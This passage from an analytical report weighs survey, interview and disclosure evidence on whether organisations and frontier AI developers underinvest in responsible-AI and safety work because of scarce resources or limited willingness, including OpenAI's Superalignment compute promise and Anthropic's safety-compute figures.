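The IAPP's later surveys treat AI as one part of digital governance, alongside privacy and cybersecurity. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) describe a survey of more than 600 respondents, run from April to June 2025, in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 professionals each picked the three most important risks to digital governance from a list of 22. Political pressure to deprioritise governance came first with 24%. A lack of budget and resources got 20% and "Business deprioritization of governance and compliance"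 got 18%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This question covers much more than AI and is about risks to the work, not present barriers to it. Still, one of its answers is the closest any of these surveys comes to offering unwillingness as an option, and respondents chose that answer about as often as a lack of money. The wording probably made it easier to choose, because a compliance manager can blame "the business" for deprioritising something without accusing a particular director.

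The IAPP has a commercial interest in the results because it sells training and certification to the people it surveys. Its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* drew on an earlier survey in which 33% cited a lack of professional training and certification and 31% a lack of qualified professionals. In the spring 2024 survey, only 13% chose the lack of training or certification, while the shortage of qualified people stayed at 31%. The two surveys offered different lists of answers, so the figures don't show a trend. The 13% figure is a little easier to trust because it is less helpful to the IAPP's business.

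### Surveys where resources rank lower

The consulting firm PwC found a different leading barrier. In autumn 2025, it asked 310 American business leaders, all at director level or above, to choose up to three of the biggest barriers to putting responsible AI and AI governance into operation (PwC, 2025). Half chose difficulty translating principles into scaled processes. The other options were cultural resistance to change, limited budget or resources, a lack of tools, unclear ownership, limited executive sponsorship, "something else" and "unsure".

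PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports how Irish organisations answered the same question. Difficulty with processes was chosen by 77%, unclear ownership by 37%, a lack of tools by 30%, limited budget or resources by 28%, and cultural resistance by 28%. Resources seem to be a minor barrier here, chosen about a third as often as processes, but the percentages throughout the survey fit a sample of just 57 organisations. The 28% would then be 16 respondents, with a margin of error of about plus or minus twelve points.

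The most common answer, difficulty turning principles into processes, also explains little. A company can have this difficulty because it has nobody to write the processes or because its product managers refuse to follow them, and the lender's manager could truthfully tick the box in either case. More organisations reported resource problems when PwC Ireland asked in other ways. In the same survey, 65% said their resourcing for responsible AI was not enough. Asked what held back their preparation for the EU AI Act, a European law that sets duties according to an AI system's risk, 53% cited limited expertise or capacity and 37% cited budget or resources. The share of Irish organisations with a resource problem is therefore 28%, 37%, 53% or 65%, depending on the question. PwC sells help with turning principles into processes, so the 28% figure suits it best.

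AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) reports a survey of more than 400 governance, risk and compliance professionals, which the software company ran with the research firm Panterra. Asked for their top barriers, 44% named a lack of clear ownership, 39% a lack of internal expertise and 34% limited resources. Fewer than 15% said the main problem was a lack of tools. This last result is more believable because it goes against the interest of AuditBoard, which sells compliance software.

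AuditBoard concluded that the barriers are cultural and structural rather than technical. Its figures support this less well than they seem to, because the survey listed expertise separately from resources, while this report counts expertise as a resource. Between 39% and 73% of respondents named at least one of the two, depending on how many ticked both, which the published totals don't show. Ownership would be the leading barrier if the share were 39%, but shortages would be far ahead of it at 73%.

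Still, unclear ownership is a strong alternative explanation to a lack of resources, because naming an owner takes little money or staff time. An organisation that hasn't named one is either not paying attention or avoiding a decision about who can delay a launch. McKinsey scored the maturity of responsible AI practices on a four-level scale. Organisations that gave the work to AI-specific roles or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those with no accountable function. However, organisations that take the work seriously are more likely both to name an owner and to build the practices. Organisations that spent $25 million or more also scored higher, but taking the work seriously could explain both their spending and their scores. A named owner with no time, like the lender's, would probably not raise the score much.

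AuditBoard's other results are harder to explain by limited resources alone. In its survey, 96% of organisations reported some board or executive engagement with AI governance and 82% were using AI across their functions, but only 25% had fully implemented a governance programme. Although 45% were investing in monitoring how staff use AI, only 28% kept the usage logs that such monitoring would normally need, and only 23% enforced access controls on AI systems. Logs and access controls are routine work for an IT department, so some organisations were paying for monitoring while skipping easier tasks. Lack of knowledge may explain this better than lack of money or willingness.

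### Whether the responsible teams are shrinking

Some surveys ask about staff and workload instead of barriers. Privacy teams are a useful case because many organisations have given them responsibility for AI governance. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Jones, Kanthasamy and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy teams had gained duties beyond privacy. Among chief privacy officers, 69% had taken on AI governance, and 55% of all privacy professionals worked in functions responsible for it.

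In ISACA's survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, which looks serious. Of the respondents, 43% called their privacy budget underfunded, 36% called it appropriate, and half expected it to shrink in the next twelve months. Respondents also reported understaffing, 47% in technical roles and 37% in legal and compliance roles.

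The evidence that privacy teams are losing people is mixed, though. TrustArc's *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report* (2026), a survey of 1,844 people, found that 62% expected demand for privacy roles at their company to rise over the next year, up from 48% a year earlier. Only 1% expected it to fall. Among companies with more than $50 million in revenue, 94% had a dedicated privacy office or team. TrustArc sells privacy software, so it has an incentive to describe a growing market.

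Several things could reconcile the two results. ISACA counted staff, while TrustArc asked for a forecast of demand, and a company can want more privacy staff after losing some. TrustArc's respondents included executives and ordinary employees as well as privacy staff, and more than half worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Neither survey followed the same companies from year to year, so ISACA's median could fall just because more people from small teams answered. There is better evidence that duties have grown than that teams have shrunk. Even if teams have stayed the same size, each person has more to do, which is what matters to the lender's manager.

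### What a tick on a barrier list can show

Most respondents in these surveys would benefit if their organisation spent more on the work. Jones and colleagues drew theirs from the IAPP's members, and *Digital governance in 2026* (LaLonde, 2026) called on the global community to take part in the next round. People who volunteer for such surveys mostly work in governance. They know best what their teams lack, and they may be right about the shortage, but they seldom see what the company would have to give up to end it.

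A team's complaint that its budget is insufficient is weak evidence of how much money it has. In the 2024 privacy survey by Jones and colleagues, about four in ten of the respondents who called their privacy budget insufficient had a budget above the median. Such a budget can still be too small, because large companies have larger budgets but also more systems to check.

Business leaders have the opposite bias. They set the budgets, so a director who ticks "limited budget" is partly describing their own decision. This might be one reason why resources ranked low in PwC's lists, where the respondents were senior managers and the most common answer was a difficulty that was nobody's fault. The lender's compliance manager would probably tick budget constraints and its head of lending would probably tick unclear processes, and both would be sincere.

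Few people would tick "we do not care enough", even in an anonymous survey, and these lists include almost no answers of that kind. The closest are a lack of executive support and a lack of board support. In 2024, 16% chose a lack of executive support, which Stanford HAI took as a sign that leadership support was not a major barrier. That inference is weak, because leaders can voice support without giving anything up, as with the board support discussed earlier.

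An organisation can say in a survey that it puts safety first without having to give anything up. In early 2025, Stanford researchers and the consulting firm Accenture asked 1,500 large organisations to choose between pairs of statements. Stanford HAI reported that 64% leaned towards "safety first" over "innovate first". Yet 58% were exploring minimally supervised AI agents instead of calling them too risky for large-scale use. At least 22% therefore did both, though some of them may have had careful pilot projects with good safeguards.

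The answers overlap as well. Suppose the lender has no data scientist who can test loan models for fairness. Its manager could report a knowledge gap because nobody knows how to run the test, a budget constraint because a specialist would cost more than the lender will pay, a technical limitation because the test doesn't exist, or a shortage of qualified professionals because the last advertisement got no suitable applicants. One missing employee could lead the manager to tick four boxes in the IAPP's list or one in PwC's. It is therefore hard to interpret the fact that knowledge gaps rank first in the AI Index. Some organisations would close the gap with a training course, and others would need to outbid a technology company for a specialist.

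The surveys are good evidence that shortages are a barrier. Thousands of people who do the work report them, in surveys with different sponsors and different lists of barriers, and it would be strange if they were all wrong. But the surveys can't show that shortages are the main barrier, because respondents who tick a barrier aren't saying whether removing it would get more work done. The surveys also provide very little evidence about frontier AI developers, which are too few to show up in samples of this kind.

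### Better questions

A better survey would ask about marginal changes and past choices. It could ask what two more people would do in their first three months, and how many more systems the organisation would have reviewed by the end of the year, rather than whether the team has enough staff. A manager who answers "none, because the product teams won't wait" has identified a binding constraint that a list of barriers would not reveal.

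A survey could also ask what happened the last time a safety review and a launch date conflicted, including which one moved, by how many days, and who decided. Managers may misremember or flatter themselves, but a specific event is harder to invent than a general attitude. To add the market test described earlier, the survey could ask how many safety posts were open, for how long and at what pay, and how many product posts the organisation filled in the meantime.

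The survey should put the same questions to the person who does the work and the person who controls the budget, and repeat them with the same organisations each year. Where hypothetical questions are unavoidable, they should include a trade-off. For example, respondents could choose between launching on time with a partial review and launching three weeks late with a full one. The length of the delay would vary between respondents. The answers would show roughly how much delay organisations say they would accept, though actual launches would be better evidence.

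The AI Index survey gives a little information about what holds organisations back, because it asked which risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. In the newer round, 74% considered inaccurate output relevant and 71% were working on it. For cybersecurity the figures were 72% and 61%, for fairness 30% and 23%, and for unintended actions by AI systems 44% and 29%. A general shortage of staff does not fully explain these gaps, because it should make them similar in proportion. Nearly every organisation that worried about inaccuracy was working on it, while about a third of those that worried about unintended actions were not. Inaccurate output annoys customers and spoils the product, so organisations have commercial reasons to fix it first. It may also be the easier problem, since methods for controlling autonomous systems are newer and fewer people know them.

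## Interviews and field studies with practitioners

Researchers who interview practitioners or sit in on their meetings can trace how a shortage of resources led to a missing fairness test, while a survey may record only that a manager ticked "limited resources". Deng and colleagues' review of responsible AI in industry covers much of this research. More than 120 of the 161 studies they read mention that companies rank responsible AI below other AI development.

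### Where the 161 studies come from

The reviewers looked for peer-reviewed studies in which researchers had dealt directly with industry practitioners. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched computer science databases by keyword, checked the first 300 results of each query in databases for other fields, and followed citations until nothing new turned up. The earliest study they found dates from 2019, and they stopped searching in August 2025. Two reviewers took notes on the papers, and the whole group then sorted the notes into themes.

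Interviews are the most common method in this research, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 studies and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature's findings about scarcity therefore come almost entirely from what practitioners told researchers.

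Most of the participants were in the United States and Europe, though the exact figures are unreliable. Deng and colleagues report that 130 of the studies included people from the United States, 62 from the United Kingdom or Europe, and nine from Asia, but elsewhere in the review they put the American share at about 38% of studies.

The figure of 120 studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a count of papers that mention a problem rather than companies that have it. Researchers in this field also read one another's work and often recruit through professional networks. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. Still, practitioners in health care, finance and consumer technology have been making much the same complaint since 2019, and recruitment alone seems unlikely to explain that.

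### Testing on the product team's schedule

Lancaster and colleagues (2024) studied how AI professionals see accountability for reducing bias. Participants had so little time that they checked their systems for bias only superficially and skipped deeper analysis that they knew how to do. According to Deng and colleagues, this is a typical result of working to product teams' deadlines.

Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, examined these pressures by interviewing 21 experts on fairness in machine learning from universities and industry. They concluded that competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win over leaders push evaluators towards "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a satisfactory outcome instead of searching for the best one. Smith's doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), includes this study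 and quotes the interviewees at length, showing how evaluations get scaled back.

Evaluators rarely own the model they evaluate, so they need the product team's help. One interviewee had heard product teams say they had no capacity that quarter and ask the evaluator to come back in three to six months, which the interviewee considered reasonable. Once the evaluation starts, little time remains. Another interviewee said that user studies are tiny because nobody can test a model on 4,000 people from every country in the two weeks before it ships. A third said that results from such small studies vary too much to support firm conclusions.

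Evaluators narrow their work to fit the time, data and access they have. One had a standard list of 12 to 15 identity characteristics and would have tested them all with unlimited time, but chose those likely to reveal the most for the effort. Two others had no demographic data, so they measured inequality across the whole platform instead, which can't show which groups lose out. A team with no access to users set up test accounts, such as one for an imaginary nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to them. These are sensible ways to cope, but a survey would count each narrowed evaluation as done.

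A second evaluator might test more characteristics, but wouldn't give the product team a free quarter or add a third week before the launch. Some limits are plainly decisions, too. Three of the interviewees described improving fairness only as far as a business target allowed, which amounts to this problem:

maximise F(m) subject to Q(m) ≥ Q₀ − X

Here F(m) is the fairness of model m, Q(m) is its business performance, Q₀ is the company's starting performance, and X is the loss the company will accept. One interviewee imagined X as a fraction of a percent of users' engagement with a social media feed. X is in effect a safety budget of the kind Redwood Research's post describes, set for a single model.

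Suppose the fictional lender can choose among three loan models. The first costs nothing and leaves a six-point gap in approval rates between equally creditworthy groups. The second costs 0.3% of profit and leaves a four-point gap, and the third costs 1% and leaves a one-point gap. If X, the most the lender will give up, is 0.5% of profit, it picks the second. An extra data scientist might find a fourth model that costs 0.4% and narrows the gap to three points. Raising X to 1% would narrow it to one point without hiring anybody. A company with a generous X and no data scientist would be willing to give up profit but would lack the staff to find better models.

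### Who gets the engineers

Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to building models first, which leaves few people able to test fairness or explain a model's outputs. Deng and colleagues also found repeated reports of too few designers, user researchers and policy staff. Some of these shortages are hard to fix even when teams are willing. In two studies that Deng and colleagues cite, internal teams were keen for outside subject experts to evaluate a model, but the experts' schedules didn't match the project's and the budget was too small. In health care, doctors and pharmacists often have no time for repeated sessions.

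Other shortages come from the hiring decisions mentioned earlier. The reviewers describe middle and senior managers who work on responsible AI themselves and still favour product teams, so executives' indifference may not fully explain these decisions. The managers may value safety less than their roles suggest, or they may answer for product targets that their superiors set. Practitioners also met resistance from leaders when their proposals would cost money or delay a launch, which is more direct evidence of limited willingness.

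Engineers ration their own time. One of Smith's interviewees said that even colleagues who believe fairness work is right have too much to do, and that other tasks will get them promoted. If a lender hired ten engineers but kept promoting people for launches, most of the new hours would probably go to launches.

Earlier research suggests that unclear roles were a problem as well as staff numbers. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova and three colleagues, 2020) studied how companies organised responsible AI work when it was still new. Partnership on AI, a non-profit involved in the study, describes 26 interviews about which company structures helped or hindered this work. Fifteen interviewees had official responsible AI roles; eight had come from outside the company and seven from other jobs within it. Most liked being able to shape the role themselves, but some work was missed because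 people were unsure whose job it was. Hiring more people into equally vague roles might not have solved this.

These early responsible AI roles were also fragile, according to studies cited by Deng and colleagues, including *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023). By 2024 and 2025, researchers were reporting more dedicated roles, though still far fewer than in core AI development. Attitudes seem to have changed faster. Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. If inattention had been the only obstacle, staffing should have caught up more than it did.

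### When a review becomes a formality

Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Scarce resources can cause this: if a company allows only two days for a required fairness assessment, staff may skip the analysis and just fill in the form, since only the form will be checked. In studies of finance, recruitment and health care, Deng and colleagues found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and a company might do it because it lacks resources or because it does not care.

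The clearest counter-example comes from a technology organisation that already provided much of the support that practitioners elsewhere say they lack. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, researchers spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing its meetings and working sessions. A governance team had produced templates, step-by-step workflows and training, but data scientists mostly ignored them. One data scientist filled in the part of a design template about data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its assessment templates after the fact, and only so that it could show clients it had complied. At project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing.

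The researchers concluded that motivation was the bottleneck, not guidance or tools. Their later experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, supports this. Some participants read surprising, concrete stories about harms that AI systems like theirs could cause, while others read plainer ones. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms and found more kinds of harm. They had no more staff or training than the others, but they faced no client deadlines during the study session, so the result can't show what they would do in a busy week.

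The field study also makes it hard to separate lack of time from lack of willingness. Its data scientists treated responsible AI as a minor risk next to client deadlines, so they lacked both time and interest, and people who have no time for a task may find it convenient to believe that it doesn't concern them. The researchers studied only one organisation and relied on notes because they weren't allowed to record. Even so, the case rules out a simple version of the resource explanation, in which practitioners would do the work if they had the tools.

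### Burnout and the volunteers who stop

When a company has too few safety staff, those staff or colleagues who volunteer take on work outside their formal roles. Many of the reviewed studies describe this as a major cause of burnout. In 2020, Rakova had already noted stress-related problems in a few interviewees.

*It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), an interview study of AI practitioners, describes how a few people take responsibility for responsible AI and their colleagues then expect them to educate the team as well. The volunteers' managers don't treat the effort as a priority and sometimes don't recognise it as AI work at all. The strain is worst when a requirement appears without warning late in development, because the volunteers must drop their own tasks to meet it. Two participants gave up their responsible AI duties.

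Each time a volunteer stops, the others have more work and become more likely to stop too. If four people at the lender share 24 hours a week of unofficial reviewing, each does six hours. When one stops, the others do eight each, and when a second stops, the remaining two do twelve. The lender never counted those hours, so a director looking at staffing figures would see no change. Practitioners also told researchers that colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose better-resourced projects, which makes the volunteers harder to replace.

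Only two people gave up, but interviews may well understate how many do, because researchers mostly find people who are still doing the work. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on large language models, acknowledges that its recruitment may have missed teams that had abandoned formal evaluation. On the other hand, people with a grievance may be keener to give an interview.

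### Small firms and start-ups

A real lack of resources is most plausible in small companies. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people from organisations that earlier research had mostly overlooked, such as start-ups, companies outside the technology industry and public bodies. These organisations faced many of the same ethical problems as large technology companies, but with less money, no in-house research team to consult, and a greater risk that the business would fail. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners in small businesses and start-ups recognised the importance of checking for bias and explaining their models. Deng and colleagues, who summarise that study, add that the pressure to survive often makes it hard for such companies to do this work.

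Part of the reason is that a test takes about as long in a small company as in a large one. A hypothetical start-up with four engineers and enough cash for 26 weeks has 104 engineer-weeks. If testing a model for bias and fixing the problems takes five engineer-weeks, that is about 5% of the engineering time it has. For a company with 400 engineers, the same work takes about 0.05% of half a year's engineering time.

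The test's share can rise well above five percent when a deadline is close. Suppose only two of the engineers understand the model, and the next round of funding depends on a demonstration in six weeks. Those two have twelve engineer-weeks before the demonstration, and the test would use more than 40% of that time. By the standard set out earlier, this is a constraint, because the start-up can't hire and train a third engineer in six weeks. If it skips the test again a year later, after investors have paid for twenty more engineers, it is making a choice.

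Founders can also believe they have to skip ethics work when they are skipping it out of habit. Vakkuri and colleagues (2020) studied how companies working in a start-up style ignore ethics, in a paper titled *This is just a prototype*. The excuse in the title is about the product's stage, so a well-funded team in a large company could use it too.

Money may matter less than the comparison with start-ups suggests. The 19 participants in *Results-Actionability Gap* worked for organisations ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies, yet had similar difficulties with evaluation. The paper attributes this to the current state of the technology. If nobody yet knows a good way to evaluate such a product, a larger budget helps only slowly. However, a sample of 19 is too small to compare companies by size, and larger studies may not have the data to do so either. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness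 Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) drew on 26 interviews but lacked systematic data on company size because participants gave incomplete answers.

### Charities and aid organisations

Non-profit organisations have tight budgets but less commercial reason to hurry than companies. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* draws on interviews with 15 people between March and May 2025, mainly from environmental groups, with a few from humanitarian and development organisations. Seven described a gap between their colleagues' everyday use of AI and the skills needed to use it reliably. The researchers attribute this more to limited capacity, including low salaries and heavy workloads, than to resistance. Funders add to the problem, since many prefer projects with low overheads and are reluctant to pay for basic computer systems.

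Eight participants also described inertia. Promising pilot projects stalled in approval or procurement, and staff remembered earlier digital projects that had failed. The researchers' sorting of these answers shows how hard it can be to tell limited resources from unwillingness. They first labelled some remarks "financial constraints" and others "business case challenges", then decided that both reflected the same barrier and grouped them under institutional inertia. Other researchers might have counted the "financial constraints" remarks as a shortage of money.

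The study is about adopting AI, not making it safe, but some of these organisations protected people by refusing some uses of AI, which takes almost no staff. One avoided AI for recruitment and for managing personal data because of concerns about bias and privacy. Another declined to use AI-supported decisions when nobody could explain the model's output. A charity that can't afford to test a hiring tool can still refuse to use it, so a lack of testers doesn't fully explain why an organisation runs an untested system. Refusing is easier for a charity whose main work doesn't depend on the tool than for a company that sells it.

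### What practitioners can't tell researchers

Interviews are good evidence of how a lack of resources affects safety work. A participant can name the test the team dropped, the launch date that left no time for it and the colleague who moved to another project. Participants can also describe things that staffing figures don't show, such as unofficial hours and reviews that exist only on paper.

Interviews and field studies are poor evidence of how common each barrier is. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of technical staff who build recommender systems at seven well-known companies, notes that those who agreed to take part probably cared more about fairness than their colleagues did. Participants also want to make a good impression, and *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* warns that they may overstate how much fairness work they do.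 Like survey respondents, they are unlikely to admit that they didn't care, so interviews probably overstate the role of resource limits relative to unwillingness.

Deng and colleagues found that researchers have concentrated on engineers, responsible AI specialists and user researchers, and have paid less attention to executives, product managers and procurement staff. Interviews with executives would help explain these barriers, since an executive who turned down a request for another tester could say what the company bought instead and how close the decision was. Deng and colleagues also call for research inside frontier AI developers, whose safety staff researchers have barely studied.

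Even a candid executive can't be certain what would have happened with more staff. A practitioner who says that two more testers would have prevented a rushed launch may be right, but is guessing about how managers would have used them. Some interviews do suggest a way to test such claims. When a product team tells a fairness evaluator to come back in three to six months, a researcher could return then too and find out whether the team made time for the evaluation or asked for another delay.

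## Staff and computing power given to safety at frontier AI developers

Most research on practitioners covers companies that use AI or build products on it. Frontier AI developers are a useful comparison because they have far more money. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), Anthropic's annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's reached about $40 billion in August. Both companies also spend heavily on chips, but if they put few people on safety work, salary costs are unlikely to be the main reason. They publish little about how they divide their staff or chips, so most of the evidence comes from outside estimates, former employees and a few recent disclosures.

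### A count from public profiles

In March 2026 the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would not provide figures, so Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used data from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who seemed to do safety work. Glass.ai identified 373 people working on safety full time, about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

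Glass.ai counted generously in some ways. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, according to the full column in Mint. But it would miss anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety, and Olson acknowledged that it probably missed some relevant staff. It is hard to say which error is larger, but for the true share to be 10%, Glass.ai would have to have missed about two in three safety staff.

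OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many employees work mainly on making advanced AI less dangerous. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company, and xAI did not reply. The objections are plausible, since the companies know what their staff do and Glass.ai has to guess. The lack of company figures is only weak evidence of neglect, because a company may not want rivals to know how it divides its staff, or may have no settled definition of safety staff.

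### How the share moves with the definition

The narrowest definition of safety staff covers only alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. A wider one adds the security engineers who protect models from theft, the teams that catch users misusing them, and the people who test them for dangerous abilities. The widest also includes engineers who spend part of their time on safety. The table applies these definitions to a hypothetical developer with 3,000 employees, including 60 alignment researchers, 240 people in the other safety teams, and 600 engineers who each spend one day a week on safety.

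| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 2% |
| Plus security, misuse and testing teams | 300 | 10% |
| Plus part-time contributors, counted by hours | 420 | 14% |
| Plus part-time contributors, counted as whole people | 900 | 30% |

The developer could truthfully report any of these shares. Counting hours gives the best measure of effort, but few research companies are likely to record how their engineers divide their time. The share also depends on which employees are included in the total. If half of the developer's employees are technical and the rest work in areas such as sales and law, the 300 people in safety teams make up 10% of all staff but 20% of technical staff.

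Estimates for the whole field also depend on whose work is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that 604 full-time equivalents were doing technical AI safety research in 2025, where two people working half-time count as one. It also counted people in non-technical work such as governance. A commenter from an academic centre listed at 25 full-time equivalents thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing the most advanced AI, which would cut the centre's total to about six.

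Another difficulty is that some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A measure of how much safety work a company does should include this work, but it should probably be left out when judging how willing the company is to work on safety, because the company would do it for commercial reasons anyway.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

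Safety researchers also need computing power, or "compute". The best-known case of a safety team that ran short of it is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it would give the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

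Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 people and moved its members to other teams. Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. They said the team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so outsiders can't check their accounts, but Leike's public statement supports them.

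The promise was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last of these readings, a small allocation in the first year broke no promise. The reference to compute secured "to date" mattered as well, because a developer's total keeps growing. Suppose the total doubles every year and the promise is a fixed share p of the first year's amount in each year. The share of the company's actual compute in year t is then

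p / 2^(t−1)

If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fixed allocation that gave the safety team 20% of it in the first year would give the team 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. If the team started at 5%, it would get about 0.6% in the fourth year. OpenAI's real growth rate may have been different, but at any high rate the promise would have taken a much smaller share of its computing power than the headline figure suggested.

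The team did get some research done. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas, and in that situation more researchers would not have helped. If each experiment needed two researchers and 500 chips for a month, for example, a team of 25 with 2,000 chips could run

min(25/2, 2,000/500) = 4

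experiments a month, although it had enough people for twelve. Compute was the binding constraint for this imaginary team, and probably for the real one.

The team's shortage was OpenAI's choice, since the company had chips and gave them to other work. The choice may have been hard, because chips were scarce across the industry in 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. The team had then lost the only member with enough influence to win compute for it. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on one person's standing, which fits what Shlegeris calls limited political will. If the other source is right, OpenAI never set aside a budget to match its promise.

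Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. This preference could justify moving compute from one kind of safety work to another, but Kahn reports no figure from them for how much compute safety work received in total.

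A shortage of compute can also lead to a shortage of people, because researchers who can't run their experiments have a reason to leave. Leike complained about compute when he resigned. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, had left by August 2024. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". After such departures, a small safety team is weaker evidence that qualified people were unavailable.

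### Later disclosures about computing power

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Within the research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classed work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work.

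Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with the 20% OpenAI promised. OpenAI's figure was a share of all the compute it had secured and was meant for one research effort, while Anthropic's is the share of its research compute used for all its safety work. If a developer used half its chips for research and half for serving customers, 6% of its research compute would be 3% of its total. Anthropic's figure also covers only a single week, which could be unusual. The company plans to publish such measurements regularly, which would make it harder to pick a flattering week.

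Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down. Anthropic seems to think its present allocation is partly due to competition. Shlegeris's "rushed reasonable developer" would say the same, but so would a company that simply put growth first. One way to distinguish them would be to see how the safety share changed after rivals agreed to slow down.

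Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). Other safety work depends more on compute than on staff. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This usually means that every 100 units of monitored work need another 20 for the monitor, which is a sixth of the total. Software does most of this monitoring, so it would barely show up in a headcount. But monitoring catches bad behaviour in existing models and does little to explain how to build safer ones, so a company can devote a lot of compute to monitoring and still leave its safety researchers short of resources.

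Headcount becomes a worse measure of safety effort as AI does more of the work. Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If some of them do safety research, the company can increase that research by giving them more compute, without hiring anyone.

Comparing developers would require common rules for counting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used and the type of work, and publish the totals. In their two made-up disclosures, capability research takes 66% of compute at a company that isn't slowing down and 20% at one that is. They think companies could cheat under simple logging, but extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute,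 auditors could easily detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but they couldn't tell whether safety research had 3% or 6%.

A developer that gives more compute to safety research must take it from other uses, and the source affects how much the developer gives up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a developer splits its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking chips from capability research delays new abilities, which gives safety researchers more time but keeps customers waiting for better models. Taking chips from customers does not change when new abilities arrive. The better source depends on how much customers would gain once the developer finishes its work on the frontier. If they would gain a great deal, the developer gives up less by taking the chips from them now. Otherwise,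 capability research should contribute too.

In the model's baseline case, moving more compute from customers to safety research early on cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk was lower. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, because nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Still, the comparison weakens the excuse that a developer can't use more compute for safety because rivals would overtake it. The developer could take the compute from customers and keep its research at full speed, though it would lose revenue. The model assumes the developer's compute is already committed, so it may understate what the developer would lose if lower revenue meant buying fewer chips later.

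### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

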